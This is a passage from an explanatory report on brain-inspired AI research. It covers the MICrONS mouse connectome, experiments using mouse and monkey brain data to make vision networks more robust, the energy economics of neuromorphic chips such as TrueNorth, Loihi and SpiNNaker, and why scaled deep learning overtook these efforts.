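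The mouse then went to the Allen Institute in Seattle, where staff cut the tissue into 27,972 slices, each about 40 nanometres thick. They watched the cutting machine in shifts around the clock for 12 days, ready to stop it if they risked losing several slices in a row. Five electron microscopes took about six months to photograph the slices and produced two petabytes of images.

At Princeton, convolutional networks lined up the slices, traced each cell from one slice to the next and picked out the synapses. From a comparison with hand-marked synapses, the researchers estimated that 96% of the software's detections were real and that it had found 89% of the synapses present. Proofreaders then joined fragments that belonged together and separated cells that the software had merged. Axons, the long thin fibres that carry a neuron's output, took the most work. One axon can need 100 to 1,000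 corrections, and a full-time proofreader makes 400 to 600 a week, so a single axon can take from a day to two weeks or more.

Finally, the team had to match the glowing cells in the recordings to the traced cells in the slices. Blood vessels and cell bodies show up in both sets of images, so they used almost 3,000 of them as landmarks. Experts matched 15,439 neurons by hand. Two automatic methods agreed on matches for 29,620 neurons, and where experts had also matched the neuron, they had chosen the same match about 89% of the time.

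Published figures for the size of the map vary because people count different things. GeekWire reported 200,000 brain cells, while IARPA gave 100,000 neurons in 2022, before the final count. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) counts only excitatory neurons with detailed reconstructions.

| Count | What it includes |
|---|---|
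| 75,909 | Excitatory neurons with recorded activity (an estimate) |
| More than 200,000 | All cells in the tissue, including support cells that are not neurons |
| 84,035 | Neurons separated from their neighbours in the larger of the map's two blocks |
| About 60,000 | Excitatory neurons with detailed reconstructions |
| 524 million | Synapses that the software detected in both blocks |
| 1,433 | Neurons with proofread axons, some more complete than others |

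The last row matters most for inferring an algorithm from the wiring. People have checked the outputs of fewer than 2% of the separated neurons. The inputs are much more reliable, because the software rarely assigns an incoming synapse to the wrong cell.

### Making a network see like a mouse

The programme's best-documented attempt at a better algorithm used recordings of brain activity from several mice, not the wiring. In *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines* (2019), which IARPA partly funded, Li, Brendel and colleagues proposed that if a mouse's visual cortex responds to two pictures in much the same way, an artificial network should too, and that this might make the network harder to confuse.

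The researchers showed the mice 5,100 greyscale photographs for half a second each and recorded about 8,000 neurons at a time in primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. They repeated 100 of the photographs ten times and used the repeats to calculate a weight for each neuron, w = σ/η, so that erratic neurons count for little. Here σ measures how much the neuron's average response varies between pictures, and η measures how much its response varies between showings of the same picture.

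The weighted responses to picture *i* form a vector (a list of numbers). The researchers subtracted the average response to all pictures and scaled the result to length one to get eᵢ. The similarity of pictures *i* and *j* is Sᵢⱼ = eᵢ · eⱼ, which is 1 if the neurons respond to both in the same pattern and −1 if the patterns are opposite.

Most pictures had appeared only once, and a neuron's response to a single showing is very noisy. So the researchers trained a small convolutional network to predict each neuron's response from the picture, the state of the mouse's pupil and its running speed. The similarities they calculated from these predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with those from repeated showings, compared with 0.39 for similarities from single showings.

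Finally they trained ResNet18, a standard image network, on a greyscale version of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories such as cats and trucks. As it learned to classify these, it also received pairs of the pictures that the mice had seen. The loss had two parts:

L = L_task + α [arctanh(S_CNN) − arctanh(S_neural)]²

L_task is the ordinary classification error. S_CNN is the similarity of the two pictures inside the network, S_neural is their similarity in the mouse brain, and α sets the weight given to the mouse data. The arctanh function stretches the scale near 1 and −1, so a mismatch there adds more to the penalty. If a pair's similarity is 0.8 in the network and 0.5 in the mouse, the arctanh values are 1.10 and 0.55 and the squared difference is 0.30. Gradient descent reduces this penalty along with the classification error.

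At the highest level of random noise, the mouse-trained network classified about 50% of pictures correctly and the ordinary one about 20%. The mouse-trained network did slightly worse on clean pictures and took about twice as long to train. A larger network on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, showed the same pattern.

The controls are the best part of the paper. Some networks trained on a shuffled table of similarities, and others on similarities from VGG19, an ordinary image network. Both helped against noise, though less than the mouse data did. Mouse recordings that skipped the cleaning step did not give the same boost as the cleaned ones.

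Li and colleagues also tested the networks with adversarial attacks, which search for the smallest change to a picture that makes a network give a wrong answer. The table gives the median size of that change, so larger values mean the network is harder to fool. Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1.

| Training | Largest change to any pixel | Overall size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
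| With VGG19 similarities | 0.0028 | 0.11 |
| With shuffled mouse similarities | 0.0030 | 0.11 |
| With mouse similarities | 0.0034 | 0.13 |
| Adversarial training | 0.029 | not given |

On the first measure, training with the shuffled table produced more than half of the improvement over ordinary training. Shuffling destroys the information about which pictures a mouse finds similar, so most of the improvement must come from something else. Even the mouse-trained network failed after a change of less than one step on the 256-step brightness scale of an ordinary digital image.

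The last row is adversarial training, which uses no brain data. Developers generate attacks while the network is learning and train it to answer correctly anyway. This method was already available in 2019 and withstood changes more than eight times as large. The researchers reported this themselves, and pointed out that adversarial training takes a lot of computation and does worse against kinds of change the network has not trained on, whereas the mouse penalty was not designed for any particular attack. That is a fair point in the penalty's favour, but the gap in robustness is very large.

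### Monkeys, fixed filters and blur

Mice have poor eyesight, so monkeys were an obvious next step. Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, recorded 458 neurons in the primary visual cortex of two macaques. They trained one network to classify pictures and, at the same time, predict how the monkeys' neurons would respond to them. Both tasks used the network's early layers, so those layers had to keep the information that the neurons responded to.

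Although its training included no distorted pictures, the network beat an ordinary one on 9 of 14 kinds of distortion. It did better with noise, blur and digital damage such as compression, but not with simulated weather such as snow and fog. The shuffled control gave no benefit here, so this is cleaner evidence than the mouse experiment that the content of the brain data mattered. The researchers still described their models as "far behind the human visual system".

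VOneNet, which Joel Dapello and colleagues published in 2020, needs no new brain recordings. It puts a fixed block of filters in front of an ordinary network. The filters match what physiologists already knew about primary visual cortex, such as which stripe widths and orientations its neurons prefer. VOneNet also adds randomness to imitate the variability of real neurons. Defences that use randomness can look stronger than they are, because the noise makes it harder for an attacker to work out which changes to the input would fool the network. In *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) studied only models without randomness for this reason, so they did not test whether the problem affects VOneNet.

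Brain-likeness and robustness tend to go together. In *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022) found that networks resembling macaque visual cortex more closely were also harder to attack. But as the title indicates, making a network robust also makes it more like the macaque's cortex, so a developer who wants robustness may not need data from macaque brains.

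The 2023 paper by Li and colleagues, largely the same group as in 2019, goes furthest in explaining the mouse result. Any picture can be separated into coarse structure, such as the outline of a dog, and fine detail, such as its fur. The researchers combined the coarse part of one picture with the fine part of another and had networks classify the result. The mouse-trained network classified these images by their coarse part much more often than the ordinary network did. It also did best against distortions made of fine detail, which is what random noise mostly is.

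This fits what physiologists know about mice. The researchers estimated that a typical neuron in a mouse's primary visual cortex responded most strongly to patterns with about 2.7 light-and-dark stripes across the pictures in the experiment, compared with about 16 for a monkey. The mouse data had made the network ignore detail too fine for a mouse to see.

If blurring explains the robustness, a programmer could add it with one line of code. The researchers put a fixed blur in front of an ordinary network, and its robustness was "on par" with that of models built to resist attacks or distortions. The mouse-trained network was not in this comparison, because it worked only in greyscale. Blur explained less of the robustness on ImageNet, which has larger pictures, and too much blur hurt performance. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) reports that removing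 fine detail also makes vision models behave more like people.

The explanation works less well for other animals. The preference for coarse structure was much weaker in the monkey-trained network, and Safarani and colleagues had already found that filtering could not fully account for their results. The newest study, *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026), examined networks trained to match brain scans of people looking at pictures. Networks matched to later areas in the chain of visual processing were more robust. These networks also relied more on coarse structure, and on a middle band of detail that people use to recognise objects. Across models, reliance on that middle band correlated with robustness at 0.98.

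Because the correlation was so strong, the researchers tested directly whether it was causal. They pushed ordinary networks towards the middle band by scrambling everything outside it in 30% or 50% of the training pictures, and the networks became less robust. Pushing them towards coarse structure made them slightly more robust, but the scans had helped much more, even though the scans had a far smaller effect on which features the networks relied on. Shao and colleagues suspect that the benefit of the scans comes from how the brain arranges categories of objects relative to one another.

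So human brain data may contain something useful that a blur does not. But this evidence comes from scanners that average over many thousands of neurons, so it doesn't show that anyone needs a map of individual synapses.

### What became of the advantage

These experiments used small pictures and networks that were modest even then, and image recognition has since improved. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million captioned pictures from the internet, without any recordings from animals. It recognized objects in sketches and other unfamiliar forms much better than earlier networks did, and it could sort pictures into new categories when given only their names. This was close to what IARPA had hoped to get from studying the cortex, which was recognition without thousands of labelled examples.

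Scale helped less against deliberate attacks. Tiny, carefully chosen changes to an image still fool large vision models, and adversarial training remains the standard defence. Brain data might still add something to either approach, and Li and colleagues suggested in 2019 that developers could combine their penalty with adversarial training. But the case for training with mouse brain data was strongest in 2019, given the networks of the time, and even then better defences were available.

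### What IARPA claimed at the end

IARPA's *MICrONS*, a summary from January 2022, states that the teams delivered algorithms with "improved robustness to noise" on difficult visual scenes. Robustness was part of the original aim, since Vogelstein had complained in 2015 that existing algorithms were brittle. IARPA did not claim that the teams had achieved the larger part, which was to build algorithms that could learn from one example, group unlabelled data and parse scenes almost as well as people do. The summary states only that the algorithms "are expected to achieve" human-like performance, and it gives no scores from Sandia's tests.

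The summary also mentions a mid-2019 proof of concept in which a "neurally informed" algorithm beat the state of the art, but it doesn't name the algorithm or the task. IARPA may have meant the mouse experiment, which dates from that year. If so, the claim can't refer to adversarial attacks, because the researchers ranked their own method well behind the best there.

John Ngai, director of the NIH BRAIN Initiative, which helped to fund the work, was more positive. In the initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*, he wrote that the answer to whether AI can improve by learning how the brain learns was now "closer to 'yes'". But his examples are discoveries about the brain, and he too expects the benefits for AI to come later.

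According to MICrONS Explorer, the project's data portal, one of those discoveries is that neurons in the map that respond to similar things are more likely to connect to each other. This is good neuroscience, but it doesn't give AI a new technique. Artificial networks already develop the same pattern on their own through gradient descent, and it matters for their performance.

The mathematician David Mumford, who had been Lee's doctoral supervisor, told Scientific American in 2016 that the recordings would be "real progress" but that he was more sceptical about transferring the results to artificial networks. When the main papers on the map came out in 2025, Tolias said that "the connectome is not necessarily the neural code". In Marr's terms, the team had described the physical level of a small piece of cortex in great detail but had not yet worked out the algorithm, though it may still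 do so. The consortium opened the data to the public in 2021, but most of the axons still need checking. IARPA's original test of whether a finished wiring diagram leads to a new algorithm has barely begun.

Meanwhile, AI has contributed a great deal to the mapping project. Jeff Lichtman, the Harvard neuroscientist on Cox's team, said in 2016 that colouring in a cubic millimetre by hand would take a lifetime "even if the whole world" helped. Convolutional networks did most of that colouring. Another network cleaned up the mouse recordings for the 2019 experiment, and Wang and colleagues trained a larger one that predicts how the mouse's neurons will respond to new videos. Clay Reid, who led the Allen Institute's part of the work, told GeekWire that people still had not verified every connection in the diagram and would need further advances in machine learning to finish.

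## Why have brain-like chips not replaced ordinary AI hardware?

Neuromorphic hardware was less risky than simulating or mapping the cortex, because engineers can build a chip that imitates neurons without understanding how the brain thinks. Several such chips work well, but nearly all AI still runs on graphics chips (GPUs) and similar processors.

The main obstacle is memory. Brain-like chips save energy when the whole network fits in memory beside the circuits that use it, and when most of its neurons are inactive most of the time. A small network in a sensor can meet both conditions, but a large language model is far too big to meet the first. The makers of ordinary AI chips have also found ways to keep memory close to the circuits without imitating neurons.

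### How a spiking neuron works

A unit in an ordinary network outputs a number, such as 0.73, each time it runs. A spiking neuron outputs either a spike or nothing, and what it does depends on its recent past. The standard model is the *leaky integrate-and-fire* neuron. It keeps a running total V, which represents the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane. In the step-by-step form that engineers use, the equation is

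V(t) = βV(t−1) + I(t)

Here I(t) is the sum of the weights of the connections that have just delivered a spike. The factor β is a little below 1, so the neuron's total, V, shrinks when no spikes arrive. When V reaches a threshold θ, the neuron sends a spike and subtracts θ from V.

Suppose β is 0.8, θ is 1 and the input is 0.5 at every step. V rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and then to 1.22, so the neuron fires at the third step, leaving 0.22. V then climbs to 0.68 and 1.04, and the neuron fires again at the fifth step. A stronger input would make it fire more often, so the firing rate can represent a quantity. With a steady input of only 0.15, V approaches 0.75 and the neuron never fires.

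This design can save energy in two ways. An ordinary unit multiplies each input by a weight. A spiking neuron only adds the weight when a spike arrives, which takes less energy. The chip also has little to do when there are no spikes. Oliver Rhodes, who works on neuromorphic systems at the University of Manchester, says in *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing* (Scallan, 2026) that his group's systems put processors to sleep until spikes arrive.

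### Training a network that jumps

The spike makes training difficult. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how a slight change in it would change the error. If a neuron's total is 0.9 and its threshold is 1, a slightly larger weight might bring the total to 0.901. The neuron still doesn't fire, so the error stays the same and the slope is zero. The output changes only at the threshold, where it jumps from 0 to 1, so the slope there is infinite. Neither slope indicates which way to move the weight.

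*Surrogate gradients* get round this by treating the jump as if it were a smooth slope when the computer works backwards to adjust the weights. The network still runs with all-or-nothing spikes. One common choice for the slope is 1/(1 + 10|V − θ|)², which gives 0.25 for the neuron at 0.9 and about 0.03 for one at 0.5. Neurons that nearly fired, or only just fired, therefore change the most.

The method works, but it takes a lot of computation and memory. The computer has to simulate every time step and store the earlier ones, so the memory it needs grows with the length of the simulation, according to *A Comprehensive Review of Spiking Neural Networks* (2023). The Human Brain Project's e-prop method avoids storing that history by having each connection keep a running trace of its own recent activity, but the gradient it computes is less exact.

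Another option is to train an ordinary network and then replace its units with spiking neurons. This preserves accuracy, but the converted network typically needs many time steps to approximate the original network's values, which makes it slow.

### SyNAPSE and the million-neuron chip

DARPA started its SyNAPSE programme hoping to find a new path to intelligent machines. The programme's best-known product was TrueNorth, a chip IBM presented in 2014. It had a million neurons and 256 million synapses, arranged in 4,096 small cores that each held their own memory. In its main demonstration, it found and labelled people, cyclists and vehicles in 400-by-240-pixel video at 30 frames a second, using about 65 milliwatts, a small fraction of what a phone uses.

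TrueNorth had as many neurons as DARPA had planned, but only 256 synapses per neuron instead of the planned 10,000, or ten billion in total. It also could not learn, so engineers trained its networks on ordinary computers and then loaded the weights onto the chip.

Yann LeCun, who then ran Facebook's AI research and had helped invent the convolutional network, criticised the chip in a Facebook post that August. He objected to IBM's choice of spiking neurons, which had never come close to the best results on a serious task such as ImageNet. He had no objection to special hardware for neural networks in general, and had worked on some himself. He argued that good results on ImageNet needed outputs with about eight bits of precision, which a spiking neuron can deliver only if the chip averages many spikes, which takes time.

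The arithmetic supports his claim. A neuron that can fire at most once per step sends between 0 and T spikes in T steps, so its spike count can represent T + 1 different values. Representing the 256 values of an eight-bit number therefore takes 255 steps. Engineers have since learned to run many networks at four bits, which takes only 15 steps, but lower precision also makes ordinary chips more efficient.

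Later work weakened LeCun's point about accuracy. In 2016 Steven Esser and colleagues at IBM trained convolutional networks for TrueNorth with a form of gradient descent that approximated the missing slope, and came close to the best accuracy of the time on several standard image and speech datasets. But IBM's later chip, NorthPole, suggests that LeCun was right about the design. It keeps TrueNorth's placement of memory beside computation and drops the spikes. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, reports that NorthPole is up to five times as energy-efficient on image recognition as Nvidia's H100, a leading GPU of its generation.

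### Two European machines

The designers of SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS, the two neuromorphic computers that the Human Brain Project supported, mainly wanted to model brains. Pipa and colleagues explain that this needs special hardware because a supercomputer typically takes several minutes to simulate one second of activity in a large network of cells modeled in detail. That is too slow to simulate learning, which unfolds over hours and days.

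SpiNNaker, built in Manchester, uses conventional digital processors like those in phones, about a million of them in its largest version. Its novelty is the network between them, which carries huge numbers of tiny messages, each indicating that a simulated neuron has fired. The simulation advances in steps of a millisecond and runs in real time, which suits robots.

BrainScaleS, from Heidelberg, imitates the brain more literally. Its neurons are analogue circuits whose voltages rise and fall as a cell's would, so no processor has to calculate them. Each module is a whole silicon wafer carrying 448 chips, and each chip has up to 512 neurons and about 115,000 synapses. The circuits run 10,000 times faster than biological neurons, so a day of brain activity takes about nine seconds.

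The project's own contribution was mostly software. Its engineers made both machines available to outside researchers and let them describe networks for either one in the same language, PyNN. The project also supported a second generation of each machine. BrainScaleS-2 can imitate a neuron's branches, which the original could not.

Several groups in the project tried to run the same model of a small piece of cortex in real time, using supercomputers, GPUs or neuromorphic machines. SpiNNaker, a neuromorphic machine built with old chip technology, was the first to succeed. The other groups then matched it with much newer technology. SpiNNaker's design was good, but its lead was brief even at simulating neurons, the task it was built for.

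Pipa and colleagues write that most of the project's AI work began on GPUs because it was unclear at the start whether neuromorphic machines could support mainstream AI at large scale with low energy use.

### Intel's Loihi

Intel introduced its Loihi chip in 2017. It had 128 cores with 1,024 neurons each, according to *Acceleration of Sparse and Irregular Workloads through Energy-Efficient Stream Extensions* (2026). Unlike TrueNorth, Loihi could adjust its own weights while running.

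Loihi 2 followed in 2021, with up to a million neurons and 120 million synapses. Programmers can write their own rules for how its neurons behave. It also has *graded spikes*, which carry a number instead of only signalling that a neuron fired. One message can then deliver what might otherwise take dozens of plain spikes. This largely answers LeCun's objection, but it also makes the chip less like a brain.

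In 2024 Intel assembled 1,152 of these chips into Hala Point, a machine about the size of a microwave oven, and installed it at Sandia National Laboratories. Intel says it supports up to 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses and draws at most 2,600 watts. A human brain has about 75 times as many neurons and runs on 20 watts. At its maximum, Hala Point therefore uses roughly 10,000 times as much power per neuron as the brain, although its neurons can run faster than biological ones.

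Loihi remains a research project. In September 2026, Intel's web page *Neuromorphic Computing and Engineering, Next Wave of AI Capabilities* still listed Loihi 2 as the company's current chip, and Intel invited researchers there to join a free community to use it. Intel also described Hala Point on the page as the world's largest neuromorphic system, but China's Darwin Monkey now has more neurons, over two billion, though fewer synapses.

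Scientists are still finding new uses for the Loihi 2 chip. *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* (2026) describes using a single chip to reconstruct images from as few basic patterns as possible, a task in which neurons compete and most end up inactive.

SpiNNaker's successor is the most commercial of the large machines. It is sold by Sparxity, a spin-off from Dresden's technical university that started in 2021 as SpiNNcloud and changed its name in October 2026. The company has made over 70,000 chips, installed 12 racks and found more than 30 customers, according to *Dresden AI chipmaker Sparxity closes Series A, taking funding to $90M* (Stanciuc, 2026). One customer is the Jülich Supercomputing Centre, which has a new system with 656,640 cores, according to *Sparxity brings sparse computing to Jülich* (Peddie, 2026).

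| System | Who makes it | Latest state |
|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth | IBM | Superseded by NorthPole, which IBM has moved towards production |
| SpiNNaker2 | Sparxity | On sale; a large system began work at Jülich in October 2026 |
| BrainScaleS-2 | Heidelberg University | Part of the EBRAINS research platform |
| Loihi 2 and Hala Point | Intel | Research use only |
| Darwin Monkey | Chinese researchers | Research machine with 960 chips, using about 2,000 watts |
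| Akida | BrainChip | On offer to chipmakers as a design they can license |
| Pulsar | Innatera | On sale for sensors and robots |

### Where the energy goes

Papers on spiking networks often estimate energy use by counting operations. The usual figures come from a 2014 talk by Mark Horowitz, an electrical engineer at Stanford, and describe chips with 45-nanometre features, which were already old then. On those chips, multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes 3.7 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule) and adding them takes 0.9 pJ. By this count, an ordinary network uses 4.6 pJ each time it multiplies by a weight and adds the result, while a spiking network only adds, using 0.9 pJ per spike.

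Some comparisons favor spiking networks even more. *Brain-Inspired Online Adaptation for Remote Sensing with Spiking Neural Network* (2024) reports an energy saving of about two orders of magnitude, but it bases the ordinary network's energy use on floating-point arithmetic and the spiking network's on whole-number addition, at only 0.1 pJ per operation. That choice alone accounts for a factor of 46.

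These counts leave out the energy needed to fetch the weight. Reading a 32-bit weight from a separate memory chip takes about 640 pJ by the usual estimate, over a hundred times as much as using it. Reading it from a small memory beside the circuit takes about 5 pJ. *Joint A-SNN* (2023) gives 10 to 100 pJ for moving 64 bits from on-chip memory, so 5 pJ for 32 bits is at the low end of the range.

Ordinary chips reduce the cost of fetching by sharing. A data centre handles many requests at once, so a chip can read a weight once and apply it to, say, 64 inputs before reading the next. A spiking chip generally can't do this, because spikes arrive at unpredictable times and each one needs its own weights. If R inputs share each read, an ordinary chip spends

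(energy of one read) / R + 4.6 pJ

on each use of a weight. If each input sends s spikes on average, a spiking chip spends

s × (energy of one read + 0.9 pJ)

The table applies these formulas to several cases.

| Chip | Where the weights are | Calculation | Energy per weight and input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 64 inputs share a read | Separate memory chip | 640/64 + 4.6 | 14.6 pJ |
| Spiking, 0.8 spikes per input | Separate memory chip | 0.8 × (640 + 0.9) | 513 pJ |
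| Spiking, 0.8 spikes per input | Beside the neurons | 0.8 × (5 + 0.9) | 4.7 pJ |
| Ordinary, 64 inputs share a read | Beside the circuits | 5/64 + 4.6 | 4.7 pJ |
| Ordinary, one input at a time | Beside the circuits | 5 + 4.6 | 9.6 pJ |
| Spiking, 0.1 spikes per input | Beside the neurons | 0.1 × (5 + 0.9) | 0.6 pJ |

When its weights are stored beside its neurons, the spiking chip uses a third as much energy as an ordinary chip that reads from separate memory. If the model doesn't fit and the spiking chip has to fetch its weights from outside, it uses 35 times as much energy as the ordinary chip. That assumes each 32-bit weight takes 640 pJ to read, which may be too high for newer memory. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) puts a read at about 5 pJ per bit, or 160 pJ per weight. At that figure, the spiking chip still uses 18 times as much energy as the ordinary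 one.

The fourth row weakens the case that spikes save the energy. An ordinary chip that keeps its weights near its processors and shares them across many inputs is as energy-efficient as the spiking chip in the row above. In that comparison, the whole saving came from moving the memory closer to the processors.

This model is rough because it ignores the energy that spiking neurons use to update their running totals, and it assumes that the ordinary network uses energy-intensive 32-bit arithmetic, which few designers would now choose. Yan, Bai and colleagues (2024) made a more careful comparison in *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives*. They paired each spiking network with an ordinary network that had the same structure and weights, and whose units could output at least as many different values. A spiking network that runs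 for five steps can express six values per neuron, so its ordinary counterpart has three-bit outputs. They then calculated the energy both would use on the same kind of chip, a grid of cores with local memory, like Loihi.

With five steps, the spiking network used less energy than its twin only if its neurons fired in fewer than 5.7% of the steps. That limit equals about 0.29 spikes per input, well below the 0.8 in the example above. The spiking network must fetch a weight again for each extra spike, while its twin fetches it only once.

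Other results depend on which network the spiking one is compared with. *Joint A-SNN* counts data movement and still finds that the spiking network uses less energy, but it compares it with an ordinary network doing full-precision arithmetic at 4.6 pJ per operation. *STEP* (2025) compares spiking transformers with ordinary transformers that use fewer bits. The spiking ones used slightly less energy for arithmetic but more overall once memory was counted.

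Size is therefore the central problem for large models. One Loihi 2 chip holds about 120 million synapses. A single Google Ironwood chip, a current processor for ordinary AI, has 192 gigabytes of memory, enough for 192 billion weights of one byte each. It would take 1,600 Loihi 2 chips to hold as many, more than Hala Point has.

Groq and Cerebras, two American makers of ordinary AI chips, have also copied the useful part of the brain's layout by keeping weights in on-chip memory, without using spiking neurons. Their chips face the same limit on model size. A Groq chip has 230 megabytes of memory, so a model with 70 billion weights needs hundreds of chips.

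### A lost lottery?

In her essay *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker, then at Google, argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Her main example is deep learning. In the 1980s, researchers already knew how to train networks with several layers, but the computers of the time were badly suited to it because they did calculations one after another. GPUs, which companies developed for video games, turned out to be very good at doing many multiplications in parallel. Neural networks took off once researchers began training them on GPUs, decades after the main ideas were in place.

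There is good evidence that spiking networks may now be where neural networks were in 1990, without hardware that suits them. GPUs work best on large tables of numbers with few zeros, so they save little work when neurons stay silent. Yet researchers usually train spiking networks on GPUs, where they must simulate every time step, so they develop their methods on hardware that runs them inefficiently. In *What Is Holding Back Neuromorphic Computing?* (Ward-Foxton, 2023), Mike Davies, who directs Intel's neuromorphic laboratory, says that the technology needs dedicated hardware and that training methods and software are still immature.

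Many more conventional chips have also struggled to compete with GPUs. Graphcore, a British company that made a processor for ordinary neural networks with a lot of on-chip memory, did badly commercially and was bought by another company in 2024. Tesla wound down Dojo, its own chip project for training AI, in 2025, though it has reportedly been partly revived. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* repeatedly identifies immature software as the obstacle for newcomers. Since even chips designed for mainstream AI have this trouble, the failure of neuromorphic chips to replace GPUs doesn't tell us much about the merits of computing with spikes.

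But the lottery can't be the whole explanation. Spiking networks have had their own hardware since at least 2014, with generous public funding and support from IBM and Intel. The comparison by Yan and colleagues is stronger evidence, because it assumes that both the spiking network and its ordinary equivalent run on the kind of chip neuromorphic engineers designed. The GPU's head start therefore plays no part, and the ordinary network still wins unless spikes are rare. This result was calculated rather than measured on real chips, and it covers only networks that represent numbers by counting spikes. A code based on the exact timing of spikes might need far fewer of them, but after decades of research no such code has become a standard way to run large models.

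Hooker's argument probably explains much of the poor software and slow progress in training. It explains less about energy, because a model that doesn't fit on the chip would use a lot of energy even if everyone had learned to program with spikes. As ordinary AI gets cheaper, a new chip must offer a larger advantage.

### Where the chips do well

Neuromorphic engineers can reply that their work should not be judged by how it performs in a data centre. Many devices have to monitor their surroundings continuously on a small battery, and most of the time nothing happens. Their networks are small enough to fit on the chip. They also handle a single stream of data, so an ordinary chip cannot share each memory read among several items. The last two rows of the energy table represent this case, with one item processed at a time and only one input in ten producing a spike. The spiking chip then uses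 about a sixteenth as much energy as the ordinary one.

Innatera, a Dutch company, sells a 2.8 by 2.6 millimetre chip called Pulsar for such jobs. Nexithon Technologies' *Innatera Put a 200-Neuron Brain in a Robot Finger* (2026) describes a robotic fingertip from the chipmaker Analog Devices that uses Pulsar. As the finger moves across a surface, a network of about 200 spiking neurons distinguishes paper, plastic, foam and wood with 98% accuracy. The network reportedly uses a twenty-fifth of the power that a conventional AI chip would. Because it runs in the fingertip, the hand can correct a slipping grip without waiting for a central processor. Another firm uses the chip to monitor machinery for faults on 600 microwatts, for under $10.

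Medical sensors are another possible use for brain-like chips. Neuroscience News' *Neuromorphic Chip Decodes Brain's Emotion Waves* (2026) reports a spiking design that classifies emotional states from electrical recordings of the scalp in 18 microseconds, using 97.5% less energy than standard models. BrainChip's Akida does similar work on a few thousandths of a watt, and NASA has evaluated it for use in space.

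Many of these figures come from companies promoting their own products, and a conventional chip tuned just as carefully for the same small job might narrow the gap. But the savings are plausible, because spiking chips should be more efficient under these conditions. These uses are also much smaller in scale than what DARPA imagined in 2008. TrueNorth has 5,000 times as many neurons as Pulsar's fingertip network.

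Some researchers still hope to run language models on brain-like chips. SpikeGPT, an early attempt, has versions with 46 million and 216 million weights. Its developers estimated that, on suitable hardware, it would use about a fifth of the energy of an ordinary equivalent. Other teams have put small language models on SpiNNaker2 and Loihi 2. In 2025, Steven Abreu and colleagues adapted a model for Loihi 2 that has 370 million weights and avoids most multiplication. Their early results suggested that it could run up to three times as fast as a transformer on a small GPU, using half the energy.

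*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* reports that the largest spiking language models are a hundredth to a thousandth the size of those in wide use, and concludes that no neuromorphic chip can run a frontier model. BrainChip is aiming for a model with about 1.2 billion weights, small enough to run inside a device without an internet connection.

Sparxity is designing data-centre chips for the many large models that now use only part of their network for each request. The chips skip the rest, a method the company calls dynamic sparsity. It hopes to answer requests up to 44 times faster on models that leave most of their network idle. The idea of working only when needed comes from the brain, but the models are ordinary ones trained by gradient descent. They still need storage for all their weights, including those a given request doesn't use.

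## Why did scaled deep learning pull ahead?

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton won the 2012 ImageNet contest with a network they trained in five or six days on two gaming graphics cards. Its five best guesses missed the correct label for 15.3% of the test photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. By then DARPA had put tens of millions of dollars into SyNAPSE.

Deep learning took the lead because its researchers could find out quickly whether an idea worked, and companies could use the ideas that did work to earn money for the next attempt. Spending on deep learning later far exceeded spending on the brain programmes, but that was not how it got ahead.

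### A loop that paid for itself

ImageNet gave researchers a common score for testing and improving their methods. Every entrant could train on the same 1.2 million labelled photographs and faced the same hidden test, so researchers could see whether a new idea lowered the error rate. The training method, gradient descent, needs only a loss function and examples, and it works in much the same way for photographs, speech or moves in a game. A trick that helped in one field therefore often helped in another a year or two later.

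Deep learning experiments gave results within days or weeks, on graphics chips whose development gamers had already paid for. By 2012, Google and Microsoft were using deep networks in speech recognition products, and Google Translate began switching to them in 2016. Services like these justified buying more chips, which allowed larger networks that performed better. By 2017, Nvidia was adding circuits designed for neural networks to its data-centre chips.

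The brain programmes had only parts of this loop. MICrONS had a score, because outside laboratories were to test its algorithms, but the map took nine years. In that time, a laboratory that trains one network a week can try about 470 ideas, and it can continue even if most of them fail. Blue Brain's researchers could check whether their model cells fired like real ones, but they had no measure of whether the simulation was getting closer to intelligence. None of these programmes had a product that could pay for a second attempt, so each depended on its sponsor to keep funding it.

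### A formula for the next purchase

For large language models, the score is the loss on text that the model has not seen. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. If it gives the actual next token a probability of p, the loss on that token is −ln p. The loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 2.30 when p is 0.1. The overall loss is the average over many tokens.

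In 2020 a group at OpenAI led by the physicist Jared Kaplan found that this loss falls smoothly as models, data and computing power grow. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, then trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the lowest loss any model could reach, which is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the added loss from having a limited number of weights, and the third is the added loss from training on a limited amount of text. The other letters are fitted constants. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, lists their original values as A ≈ 406.4, B ≈ 410.7, α ≈ 0.34 and β ≈ 0.28.

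Such small exponents mean steeply diminishing returns. Halving the size penalty takes nearly eight times as many weights, and halving the data penalty takes about twelve times as much text. But a company could now estimate what it would get before it spent the money. The European Commission had no comparable way to estimate how much closer another €100 million would bring the Human Brain Project to a working mind.

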